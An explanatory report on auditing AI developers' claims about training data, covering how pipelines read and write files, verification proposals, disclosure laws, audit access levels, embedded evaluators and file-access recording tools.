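# Auditing what data AI training and evaluation pipelines read and write

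## What training and evaluation pipelines read and write

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. A training program sets them by working through a very large body of text and adjusting them after each portion. Developers make public claims about that text, such as how much there was, what they left out, and whether the questions they later used to test the model stayed out of training. An independent auditor could keep an access record, a log of which program read or wrote which data, when, and how many bytes, and check the claims against it. Whether this works depends on what the programs read and write, which differs a good deal between stages of development.

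Most data in a training cluster sits in files, which a file system tracks on one disk or across thousands of disks shared by many machines. Ordinary programs cannot access the disks directly. To open or read a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is therefore a good place to record file access. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) describes recording inside the kernel as efficient and as giving deep visibility. Commercial clouds often keep large collections in object storage instead. Programs fetch named items from it over the network, so the kernel on the program's machine handles network traffic rather than a file.

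### From a web page to a training step

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of how text gets into a model. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. Web pages enter the pipeline through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team used 104 of the archive's snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. A program extracted the text from each page's HTML. Filters then removed pages that had blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, or were not in English, among other things, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

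The team then removed duplicates. They found exact copies using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Identical texts have identical hashes, and any change to a text changes its hash. Removing exact copies reduced the number of documents by 67 percent. Two further passes removed near-copies and repeated passages, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

Each stage reads the previous stage's output and normally writes new files, so a web page, such as a recipe, ends up in several versions. If a filter has removed a cookie notice from the page, the hash of the original no longer matches any later version. An auditor therefore cannot rely on hashing a page from the web and looking for that hash in the final training set.

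If the recipe passes the filters, how often it is used still depends on its topic and quality. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web documents into 480 groups by topic and quality and sampled from them at different rates, together with scientific PDFs, code and mathematics. In one example of their sampling curves, the worst 40 percent of documents are dropped and the best 5 percent are repeated seven times. A pool of 9.31 trillion tokens became a training mix of 5.93 trillion. A token is the unit of text a model works with, often a fragment of a word. To choose the rates, the team trained many small models on candidate mixes, roughly five for every category of data. These experiments also read training data, so an auditor who totals all reads in the cluster would count them along with the main training run.

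Before training, a tokenizer converts the text into tokens, stored as numbers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions trained on a supercomputer. The tokenizer read compressed tables of text from a shared file system and wrote pairs of files, each consisting of a large file that holds only a sequence of token numbers and a compact index that marks where each document begins. The output took up about 63 terabytes in some 2,800 large files, or shards, of about 22 gigabytes each. After this step, the recipe is a stretch of numbers somewhere inside a shard rather than a separate file, so a log of file names alone cannot show whether the training program read it.

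File sizes are still informative because they can be checked against other published figures, even when none of the figures were published for an audit. If each Apertus token took four bytes, 63 terabytes hold about 15.75 trillion tokens. Coles and colleagues also report that tokenizing the full dataset took about 60 node-hours (hours of work by one machine), at 51 to 72 million tokens per second per machine. That comes to about 15.6 trillion tokens at the top speed, within 2 percent of the estimate from file size, but only 11 trillion at the bottom speed.

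In each training step, the program loads one batch of tokens. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the figures for one model. Each batch has 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which comes to 64 mebibytes at four bytes per token, and each step takes 2.5 seconds. The entire run therefore reads training data at about 27 megabytes per second, a rate that a laptop's drive could supply.

Even this small number of bytes is hard to count. Training programs often use memory mapping, in which the kernel makes a file appear as part of the program's memory, so the program gets the contents without making a read call. The kernel also keeps recently used file contents in a cache in spare memory, and repeated reads served from it never reach the storage system. In the workloads of *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (2026), most reads finished within microseconds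 from this cache, and reads that went to shared storage added 10 to 100 times the delay. A recorder at the storage system and one on the training machine can therefore correctly report different volumes for the same step.

### What training writes

The largest files a training run writes are checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, often with the working state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Developers need them to resume long runs after a crash. The run copies each checkpoint from the memory of the GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) to the memory of the host machine, often then to a local disk, and finally to shared storage. According to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025), the GPUs write their portions in parallel, which produces hundreds to thousands of separate files per checkpoint. The run also writes much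 smaller logs that record the error at each step, the speed, the settings and the time.

Checkpoints also affect what a pipeline reads. The Apertus scripts wrote a last checkpoint shortly before each job's time on the supercomputer ran out, and the next job resumed from it. After a crash, the program goes back to the latest checkpoint and rereads the batches that came after it, so more bytes are recorded as read than shaped the final weights. A finished model can also come from a program that reads no text, such as one that merges weights. Ettinger and colleagues ran one training stage of their larger model twice in parallel and then merged the two sets of weights. To trace the released file back to its data, an auditor has to follow the checkpoints through such merges.

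### Reinforcement learning

After this first long phase, pretraining, developers refine the model on smaller datasets, and many then apply reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, and a checking program or a second model scores the answer. The training program then uses the model's scored answers as training data, adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For Olmo 3, the stored part of this dataset was about 100,000 prompts. A central training program (the learner) put prompts in a queue. Copies of the model (the actors) took them out, wrote answers and returned them through a results queue. The answers could run to 32,000 tokens and averaged more than 10,000. For the larger model, generating them took 20 machines, while the training itself took 8. A recorder that watches only files would capture the prompts but miss nearly all the text from which the model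 learned. *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* likewise found that reinforcement learning had negligible storage traffic, because the data was generated in memory during the run. A developer may save the answers for debugging, but the method does not require it.

Some scores that influence a model's weights come from outside the training machines and appear in no training file. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used a commercial cloud service to run model-written code against tests, and Qwen3 32B, another developer's model, to grade chat answers.

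### Evaluation

The evaluation harness, the software that tests a model, follows a simpler pattern. It loads a checkpoint, reads test items from a file or a download, passes them to the model, collects the outputs, scores them against an answer key or has a judge score them, and writes the outputs and scores to disk. Developers run the harness throughout development to compare candidate checkpoints by their test scores.

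Data-preparation programs may also read test files. To keep test questions out of the later training stages, Ettinger and colleagues compared the training data for those stages with the test sets and removed examples that matched at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. An access record of such a program opening test files may therefore come from a developer keeping test questions out of training as promised, so the auditor has to find out what the program wrote afterwards. The same team states that it did not evaluate Olmo 3 on four held-out benchmarks before release, but an outsider has no way to check that those reads did not happen.

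### Why publications do not settle the matter

Even in this unusually open release, the published training mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs, as Ettinger and colleagues note in a footnote. Readers have to trust that the reconstructions are accurate, though there is no reason to doubt it. Aguirre and Millet (2024) make the general argument in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that training the same model twice from identical code and data can give different weights, and that few could afford a second run at large scale. Publishing the code and data therefore does not prove that they produced the weights.

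Most developers publish far less. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators, using a custom six-field reproducibility rubric to assess whether a reader could validate each claim from the released information alone. Only 21 percent, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and missing access to the context in which the developer had run the evaluation. The study is a proof of concept and covers claims about performance, safety and reliability in general, so the figure is not a rate for data claims. But data claims can easily be ambiguous too. "Trained on six trillion tokens" could mean distinct tokens, tokens counted with their repeats, or the size of a mix that the run never finished. The larger Olmo 3 model, for example, stopped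 after 5.5 trillion tokens of a 5.93-trillion-token mix.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* applied a looser test to 412 claims from model cards (the short descriptions that accompany released models) and from reports by the HELM benchmark project. Overall, 38.1 percent of the claims were well supported, compared with 26.3 percent of the safety claims.

Better writing would fix some of this, but not the lack of access. Companies commonly justify that lack by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process*. Regulators are not well placed to fill the gap either. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) judges that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably cannot investigate misleading data disclosures because they lack AI expertise.

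### Where the idea comes from

The recording half of the idea comes from storage engineering. Slow storage leaves expensive chips idle, so engineers built tools that record file activity to find the bottlenecks. The results can be unintuitive. Coles and colleagues found that the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus put a heavier sustained read load on the file system than the 70-billion-weight version, even on fewer machines, because a smaller model processes tokens faster. Such studies provide tools and typical figures for an audit, but they assume cooperation, because nobody in a performance study has a reason to hide a read.

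Methods for checking training runs have their roots in arms control. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for a government to confirm that a company or a rival state has kept to agreed rules on large training runs. A Prover trains the model, and a Verifier, who does not trust the Prover, checks that the rules were followed. Software built into the chips saves a copy of the weights in memory at random moments and stores its hash where the Prover cannot alter it. The Prover must also keep a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in the order of use, and a series of checkpoints. At first the Verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.

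Later, the Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them on a cluster that both sides trust, because repeating the full run would take as much compute as the original. A segment passes if the distance between its final weights in the transcript (W) and in the repetition (W′) is below a small tolerance ε. The tolerance is necessary because hardware noise makes even faithful repetitions produce different weights. Once the transcript has passed, the Verifier can run agreed checks on the data it contains.

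Shavit presents this as a high-level design with open problems. Other researchers had already published ways to fool the segment check in its original form. One remedy is to make the Prover commit to the data before training starts, but how to do that in reinforcement learning is not obvious, because the data do not exist yet at that point.

The transcript is also the developer's own account of what the model read. The Verifier could check it against a separate access record from the storage system or the kernel. Audits that combine the two are largely a proposal, and nobody appears to have published one of a frontier developer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifiable audits among its unsolved problems.

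The nearest working examples are small. Aguirre and Millet demonstrated AICert, which uses a security chip to bind hashes of the training data to the resulting weights. It covers only fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), and no third party had audited it at publication. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, logged the use of individual training samples in research models, including medical ones, and protected the log with hashes. Their recorder runs inside the training pipeline, so it relies on the operator to install it honestly. Only designs exist at the scale of a data centre. *Summary* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a device that would tap every cable into and out of an AI facility and send hashes of the traffic offsite. Auditors could later challenge the owner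 to reproduce the inputs that match those hashes.

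## Fixing the claim, the threshold and the auditor's access

An access record can settle only questions about reads and writes, but developers rarely phrase their claims in those terms. *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, describes how the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewed ten large model developers and objected to vague wording, such as statements that "training data may incidentally include personal data". No log could refute such a statement, because "may" is consistent with anything the auditor finds. The auditor and the developer therefore have to rewrite the claim before recording anything, so that both know what observation would make it false.

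A recent promise to publishers shows how much rewriting a claim can need. According to Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to support a line that publishers can add to their sites' robots.txt file, which tells web crawlers what they may fetch. The line lets a publisher refuse the use of its pages for AI training. Suppose a developer announces that it "respects publishers' choices on AI training". The developer would need to date this claim, because Anthropic is already adopting the signal, OpenAI has promised to honour it within months, and Google aims for 2027. It would also need to specify which copies of a page it means, because the same article can arrive through Common Crawl, a licensed archive or another site that reposted it, and a refusal on the publisher's own site may not cover those copies. Finally, it would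 need to define "use", because a filter may read a page only to discard it.

A testable version would be, "No training shard for model M contains text from the listed pages, if our own crawler fetched them after the site first displayed the refusal." The auditor can then list the pages with dates, find every program that opened the crawler's files, and search what those programs wrote. An audit could show this claim to be false, though it is narrower than the original announcement and will disappoint some publishers.

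A testable claim generally specifies the data, the model or training run, the programs whose reads count as use, the period, and how much undeclared data both sides will ignore. The best way to specify the data is with a manifest, the developer's list of data items with their sizes and hashes.

### Six kinds of claim

Most claims about data fall into one of six kinds. The examples in the table are invented, but developers make statements much like them.

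| Kind of claim | Example | What the auditor measures | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This data was used | "We trained model M on the licensed news archive." | Reads of the archive's shards by M's training program | No such reads in a record that covers the whole run |
| This data was not used | "No customer conversations went into model M." | Every read by the training program and by the programs that prepared its data | One read of a conversation whose text went into a training shard |
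| This much was used | "M trained on 6 trillion tokens, counting repeats." | Bytes read, divided by bytes per token, minus rereads after crashes | A total outside the agreed tolerance |
| It was used at this time or in this order | "We first used dataset D in March." | Times of reads, matched to runs and training steps | A read in February |
| These two stores were kept apart | "No data passed from the medical records store to the training store." | Accesses to both stores by program and account, including copies through third locations | One program that copied records from one store to the other |
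| This data was deleted or never kept | "We delete user uploads within 30 days." | Writes, deletions and an inventory of what remains in storage, backups included | A successful read on day 31, or a surviving copy |

A claim that a developer used an archive should state what share of the archive it trained on. Otherwise, the developer could read the whole archive, train on a tenth of it, and still say truthfully that it had "used" the archive. The auditor also has to follow the data from the original files through the preparation programs to the shards, since the training program reads the shards and never opens the originals.

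Claims about dates are hard to check because a developer may use a dataset in the small experiments that set the data mix, months before training the final model on it. If the claim is about first use in development, the record has to start with those experiments, and its times have to come from a clock that the developer cannot set. For claims about order within a run, the auditor should also allow for data loaders that fetch some batches ahead of time, because the order of reads then only approximates the order of training.

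Separation can be a claim about permissions (the training cluster cannot reach the medical records) or about events (the cluster did not reach them). The auditor checks the first claim by inspecting accounts and network rules, and can check the second against an access record. The first can be false while the second is true, for example if an administrator grants access for a day and nobody uses it.

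A claim to have deleted data must account for copies. Deleting a web page from the raw text store leaves its cleaned version, its tokens in a shard, and any backups of these. If the claim covers the data in every form, the auditor needs to know what forms it took. A claim that the developer never kept something is easier to check in one respect, because the auditor can watch writes as they happen. If a developer says it keeps no model-written answers from reinforcement learning, for instance, the auditor should see none written to disk.

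### One read against a complete record

A claim of "not used" is harder to support than to refute, which the right-hand column of the table does not show. A single entry in the access record can refute it. To support it, the auditor must show that the record would have contained any forbidden read that happened. This requires nearly complete coverage, where coverage is the share of all real reads and writes that the recording method captures.

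A recorder that captured "nearly" all reads, say 99 percent of the 63 terabytes in the Apertus shards, would still miss 630 gigabytes, or about 157 billion tokens at four bytes each. A dataset that the developer promised to leave out could easily fit in that gap. The missing reads are also unlikely to be a random one percent. A recorder that cannot detect reads through memory mapping will miss every file that a program reads this way, so a clean record from a year of such monitoring is hardly better evidence than one from a week.

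The same reasoning applies to separation, deletion and first use, since each includes a claim that something did not happen. By contrast, a few recorded reads give some support to a claim that the developer did use some data, while refuting that claim requires a record complete enough to rule out reads that the recorder missed.

The auditor needs to investigate a recorded read of forbidden data before calling the claim false, because backup programs, virus scanners and the filters that remove test questions all open files for innocent reasons. The claim should therefore name the programs whose reads count. Otherwise the developer will respond to every finding by saying the read was innocent, and will sometimes be right.

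### How small is too small to matter

Financial auditors call an error material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A data audit needs a similar threshold, below which undeclared data does not change the conclusion. The nearest published wording is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers. One of its sample conclusions is that compute accounting (tracking how a company uses its chips) confirms "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". That threshold applies to the size of training runs, but a threshold for data has to take a different form because a small dataset can matter a lot.

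The auditor should fix the threshold before seeing any results. Every large cluster will produce some reads that nobody can fully explain, such as those left by abandoned experiments or restarts after crashes. Suppose 200 gigabytes remain unexplained. Without a threshold, the developer can call this noise, a critic can call it a hidden dataset, and the auditor has to pick a number while knowing whom it will favour. The threshold also determines how complete the recording has to be, and nobody can improve the coverage of a run that has already finished.

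The right threshold varies widely between claims. If a developer says it trained on 6 trillion tokens, an error of one percent is 60 billion tokens, and few readers would care. But if it says it removed documents about dangerous pathogens, missing even a few could matter. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, which covers a trial described below, warns that large models can learn effectively from even a few loosely related documents. Sixty documents of 1,000 tokens each would take up 240 kilobytes, about one part in 260 million of the Apertus shards, which is too little for any measurement of volume to detect.

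The threshold can be a percentage of bytes for claims about quantity, but it should be a number of items for claims that certain data was excluded. For customer records or test questions, that number might be zero. To apply an item threshold, the auditor must examine the content or hashes of it, because byte counts cannot show whether a few particular documents are present. A later section on comparing recorded with declared data covers what differences each method can detect.

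The threshold should apply to the total over the whole audit, because a developer who knows that nobody checks anything under 10 gigabytes could bring in a large dataset in small pieces. It should also specify whether repeats count, since a small undeclared source repeated many times could have more influence than its size on disk suggests. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own criteria instead of only validating those the company has chosen. That seems especially sensible here, since the developer benefits from every increase in the threshold.

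### What developers must disclose

Two laws already require developers to publish information that an auditor could start from. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For the volume of text, the developer picks one of three broad bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle band includes both Olmo 3 and a model trained on one six-hundredth as much text. For scraped websites, large developers must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, so they may still have scraped a site that isn't on the list.

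California's AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to systems made available to the public since January 2022, and requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings, which Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, give the number of data points, and say when they collected the data and first used it. They must also say whether they bought or licensed datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, and whether they used synthetic data. They may give the number of data points as a general range, and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing. The law does not define how much detail a "high-level summary"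 needs.

The dates of first use may be the most valuable part for an auditor, because a read before a stated date would refute it. The counts are less useful, because an auditor can convert a range of "data points" into bytes only if the developer explains what one data point is.

Compliance has been limited. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five EU summaries against their own framework. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of March 2026, they had found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, although the duty to publish one had applied since August 2025. Some companies had published a paragraph or two in other documents. The Commission gained the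 power to enforce the duty only on 2 August 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count since.

OpenAI has published a disclosure under California's law. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the disclosure names publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but doesn't tell copyright holders whether their work is included. xAI sued instead, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. In late October, Orr still described early compliance with both laws as broad and vague at best.

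Orr's main objection is that even a detailed list of contents would show what went into a dataset but very little about why. For example, it would not explain how a developer's crawler chose which pages to fetch first, although such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Teams build datasets by trial and error but afterwards document the work as an orderly sequence, so outsiders cannot see which decisions they might have contested. Orr borrows the phrase "transparency theater" for the result. Mondaq reports the opposite worry from industry, that detailed disclosure would let competitors reverse-engineer a training strategy.

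Blankvoort and colleagues defend the EU template while acknowledging its significant shortcomings. Without some information about the data, copyright holders cannot check whether developers respected their preferences, and privacy regulators cannot assess whether a model might have trained on sensitive information. The passing grades also weaken the argument that the duty is too burdensome, because if small open-source teams can meet it, the richest AI companies can too.

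An access record could answer part of Orr's objection. It would show which programs read the crawled pages, how much each program wrote out, and how often the team changed its approach, but not why. The summaries also help the auditor, because developers publish them before the audit and cannot quietly change them after seeing the results. But a phrase as vague as "publicly available internet sources" leaves almost nothing to refute, so the auditor would first have to negotiate a more precise claim.

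### How much access each level of audit needs

Agreeing on a precise claim is of little use if the auditor cannot see the evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several forms of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system, such as code, documentation and training data. Under this classification, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to evaluate data, even with complete access to the weights.

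Brundage and colleagues grade auditors' access on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give rough cost estimates with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access to data and logs | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's written assurances about training | Undisclosed training runs and any intentional concealment |
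| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, subsets of the training data, records of compute allocation | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
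| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs across the infrastructure that reveal tampering, with checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques that the designers did not know about |

The lower two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, which fits the asymmetry described above. At AAL-2, a sampled log might contain a read that refutes "not used", but a sample without one supports the claim only if the auditor assumes that the rest of the log is similar. An audit can support the claim without this assumption only from AAL-3 upward. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and consider AAL-4 infeasible for now. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, so they have an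 interest in demand for them, but the paper is explicit about what the lower-level audits would miss.

The paper also recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. For data claims, this would mean reporting "not used" as unsupported whenever the developer declines to show the relevant logs.

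### Internal auditors, and questions without reading

Internal audit is attractive because developers are reluctant to show logs and data to outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, including logs, code and infrastructure. An internal team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm would, but raises more doubts about independence. The paper also discusses a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in external specialists.

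Gomez and colleagues expect audit findings about logging and access controls to stay valid longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because these systems change more slowly. Conventional IT auditors can also do much of the work. An internal team could keep the recorder running all year, while an external auditor tests it and checks samples. The external auditor is still necessary because a claim made to the public needs support from someone the developer does not employ.

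Another way to protect secrets is to let outsiders ask questions about data that they cannot read. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with EleutherAI, a research group that acted as the developer and hosted a private training dataset. The evaluator wrote and tested a search program on mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but none of its contents, and then submitted the code to EleutherAI. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real data, inspected the results, and released only a summary.

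The dataset held over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Security Institute had supplied some about biological agents. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless agents by keyword. For "subtilis", a soil bacterium, precision and recall were both 0.79, meaning that 79 percent of the documents the search returned were relevant and that it found 79 percent of the relevant documents. For "influenza", precision was 0.21 and recall was 0.57. For "RSV", a respiratory virus, precision was 0.11 and recall was 0.60.

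The trial demonstrated access, and the two organizations did not try to optimize the search. Still, a search that misses 43 percent of the relevant documents can refute a claim that material was removed, but gives the claim only weak support when it finds nothing. The evaluator also needed the known answers to calculate recall, and a real auditor would not have them.

OpenMined leaves a more basic problem to future work, which is how to give the evaluator confidence that the query ran as specified on the promised data. A dishonest developer could run the query on a cleaned copy of the data. An access record would help, because the auditor could compare hashes of the files the query read with hashes of the files the training program read. Brundage and colleagues mention a later test of OpenMined's software with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, which used protected areas of the chips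 but only on small systems outside production.

### Legal powers and embedded evaluators

No current law seems to give an auditor routine access to data logs. In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model using access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions storage logs, although a demand for further information could presumably cover any logs a developer had kept. The EU's AI Office sent formal requests to leading developers under its new powers on 24 August 2026, but Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that these concerned security practices.

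Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how three American states have started to build an auditing profession. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers and sets rules for access, record retention and publication. California's SB 813 starts a process for setting audit standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone else from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of licensing. The campaign group's account does not mention data logs for any of these laws. The Illinois law centres on each developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks, so its audits would probably cover training data only where the developer makes commitments about it in that plan.

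The deepest access in 2026 has come from voluntary agreements. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this, which is that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Such tests also come too late to check claims about data, because a finished model contains no log of what its training program read.

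Anthropic has so far gone further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. It described training information as too commercially sensitive to publish and presented evaluator access as the alternative. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Customer data and model architecture remain off limits. METR therefore could not read customer conversations to check a claim that none went into training, but it could in principle check the claim from file names, hashes and byte counts if Anthropic provided them.

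OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement as saying that assessors may receive training and evaluation data, source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the six researchers will get relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning runs, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

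Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. That reporting term would be valuable in a data audit, because readers need to know which logs the auditor asked for and did not get.

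Critics say the companies have too much control over the evaluations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the evaluators and choose which staff they meet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Anthropic's financial ties are also a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

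For data claims, the purpose of these agreements is a bigger limitation than their terms, because the evaluators are there mainly to study how models behave and how well the companies manage risks. None of the terms described above lists a record of file access, although employee-like access might include one. Even then, an evaluator who arrives after a training run can read only the logs that the developer chose to keep, and storage systems do not necessarily log every read. An auditor who wants to test what a model was trained on needs an agreement before the run starts, with the right to install a recorder or inspect the developer's own.

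## Recording file access on the training machines

An auditor allowed to install a recorder must choose where on the machine to put it. When a training program loads a batch, its data-loading code calls a library function, the library makes a system call, and the kernel checks permissions before fetching the data. The recorder can go at any of these points. A recorder in the training code can note what the data was for, such as step 4,000 of the main run, but it misses any program that lacks the recorder's code. A recorder in the kernel can cover every ordinary program on the machine, but its entries show little more than which process accessed which file and how many bytes it transferred.

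### Hooks in the training code

A hook is code that runs whenever a program reaches a certain point, in this case to write a log entry. The developer's engineers have to add hooks or let the auditor add them. DFTracer's *AI/ML Tracing Guide*, the manual for a recording tool from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes hooks that label each event with the training step and the epoch (one pass through the dataset). Recorders in the kernel cannot supply these labels. The guide also shows that one line of code can turn off a whole category of events, such as data loading, so the auditor needs a copy of the settings along with the log.

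*Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* measured how much hooks can miss. NIO Bench replaces Python's functions for opening, saving, loading and renaming files with versions that also write a log entry. Each entry contains the time, file path, number of bytes, process and thread numbers, and phase of the run. The researchers ran strace, which records system calls, at the same time.

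The paper describes training six types of model: a language model, a vision transformer (used here to label images), a diffusion model (which generates images), a spiking neural network, a small conventional network, and a reinforcement learning agent that played Space Invaders. The runs were short and all used a single RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. The paper gives their total length as about two hours in one place and about 22,000 seconds, or six hours, in another.

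For the vision transformer, the hooks logged about 13 operations, while strace logged about 12 million system calls. The hooks covered only the main process, but the program used separate worker processes to load images in parallel. These counts exaggerate the difference, because loading one image takes several system calls. Ten passes through 118,000 images make 1.18 million image loads, or about ten calls per load. Still, a log with 13 entries for over a million loads is no use to an auditor. The reinforcement learning agent read almost nothing from disk.

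Hooks can cover worker processes if the engineers start the recorder in each of them. DFTracer's documentation describes a hybrid mode that records both the main process and the workers it starts. A hook that runs once per sample should take little time compared with a training step, although NIO Bench reports no run times without its recorders.

### Intercepting library calls

Programs usually make system calls through a shared library. On Linux, a user can load another library ahead of it that has functions with the same names. The program then calls the substitute function, which logs the request and passes it on. This technique, called preloading, requires no changes to the training code and no administrator rights, only a setting in the command that starts the job. It does not work for statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of the library functions.

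Darshan is a recording tool for supercomputers that uses this technique. By default, it writes one summary for each run of a program, with totals for each file. These totals could help test a claim about how much a program read or wrote, but not about the order in which it did so. A tracing mode adds an entry for each read or write. According to NERSC, an American supercomputing centre, each entry contains the type of operation, the requesting process, the position in the file, the size, and the start and end times.

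According to Darshan's documentation, tracing is off by default and limited to 2 mebibytes of memory per module unless the user changes the limit. If an entry's position, size and two times take eight bytes each, 2 mebibytes hold about 65,000 entries. A single process that loaded NIO Bench's 118,000 images once would exceed that. An auditor who relies on Darshan has to check that users raised the limit.

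Darshan originally supported only programs that use MPI, a message-passing system common in scientific simulations. Users have to set an extra option to record other programs. Argonne National Laboratory explains that this requirement avoids producing logs for everyday commands such as ls and git. An auditor may want some of those logs, because an ordinary copy command can move data from a restricted store to the training store. More seriously, NERSC warns that Darshan does not work correctly with multiple processes started through Python's multiprocessing module. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, starts its data-loading workers this way, so Darshan can miss the same reads that the hooks in NIO Bench miss.

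*Recorder* (Wang, Yildirim and colleagues, 2025) describes a preloaded tool that stores more about each function call: the function's name, all its parameters, its return value, the start and end times, the thread, and whether the program made the call directly or through another library. Users can restrict recording to certain folders, which reduces the volume but means the auditor has to approve the list of folders.

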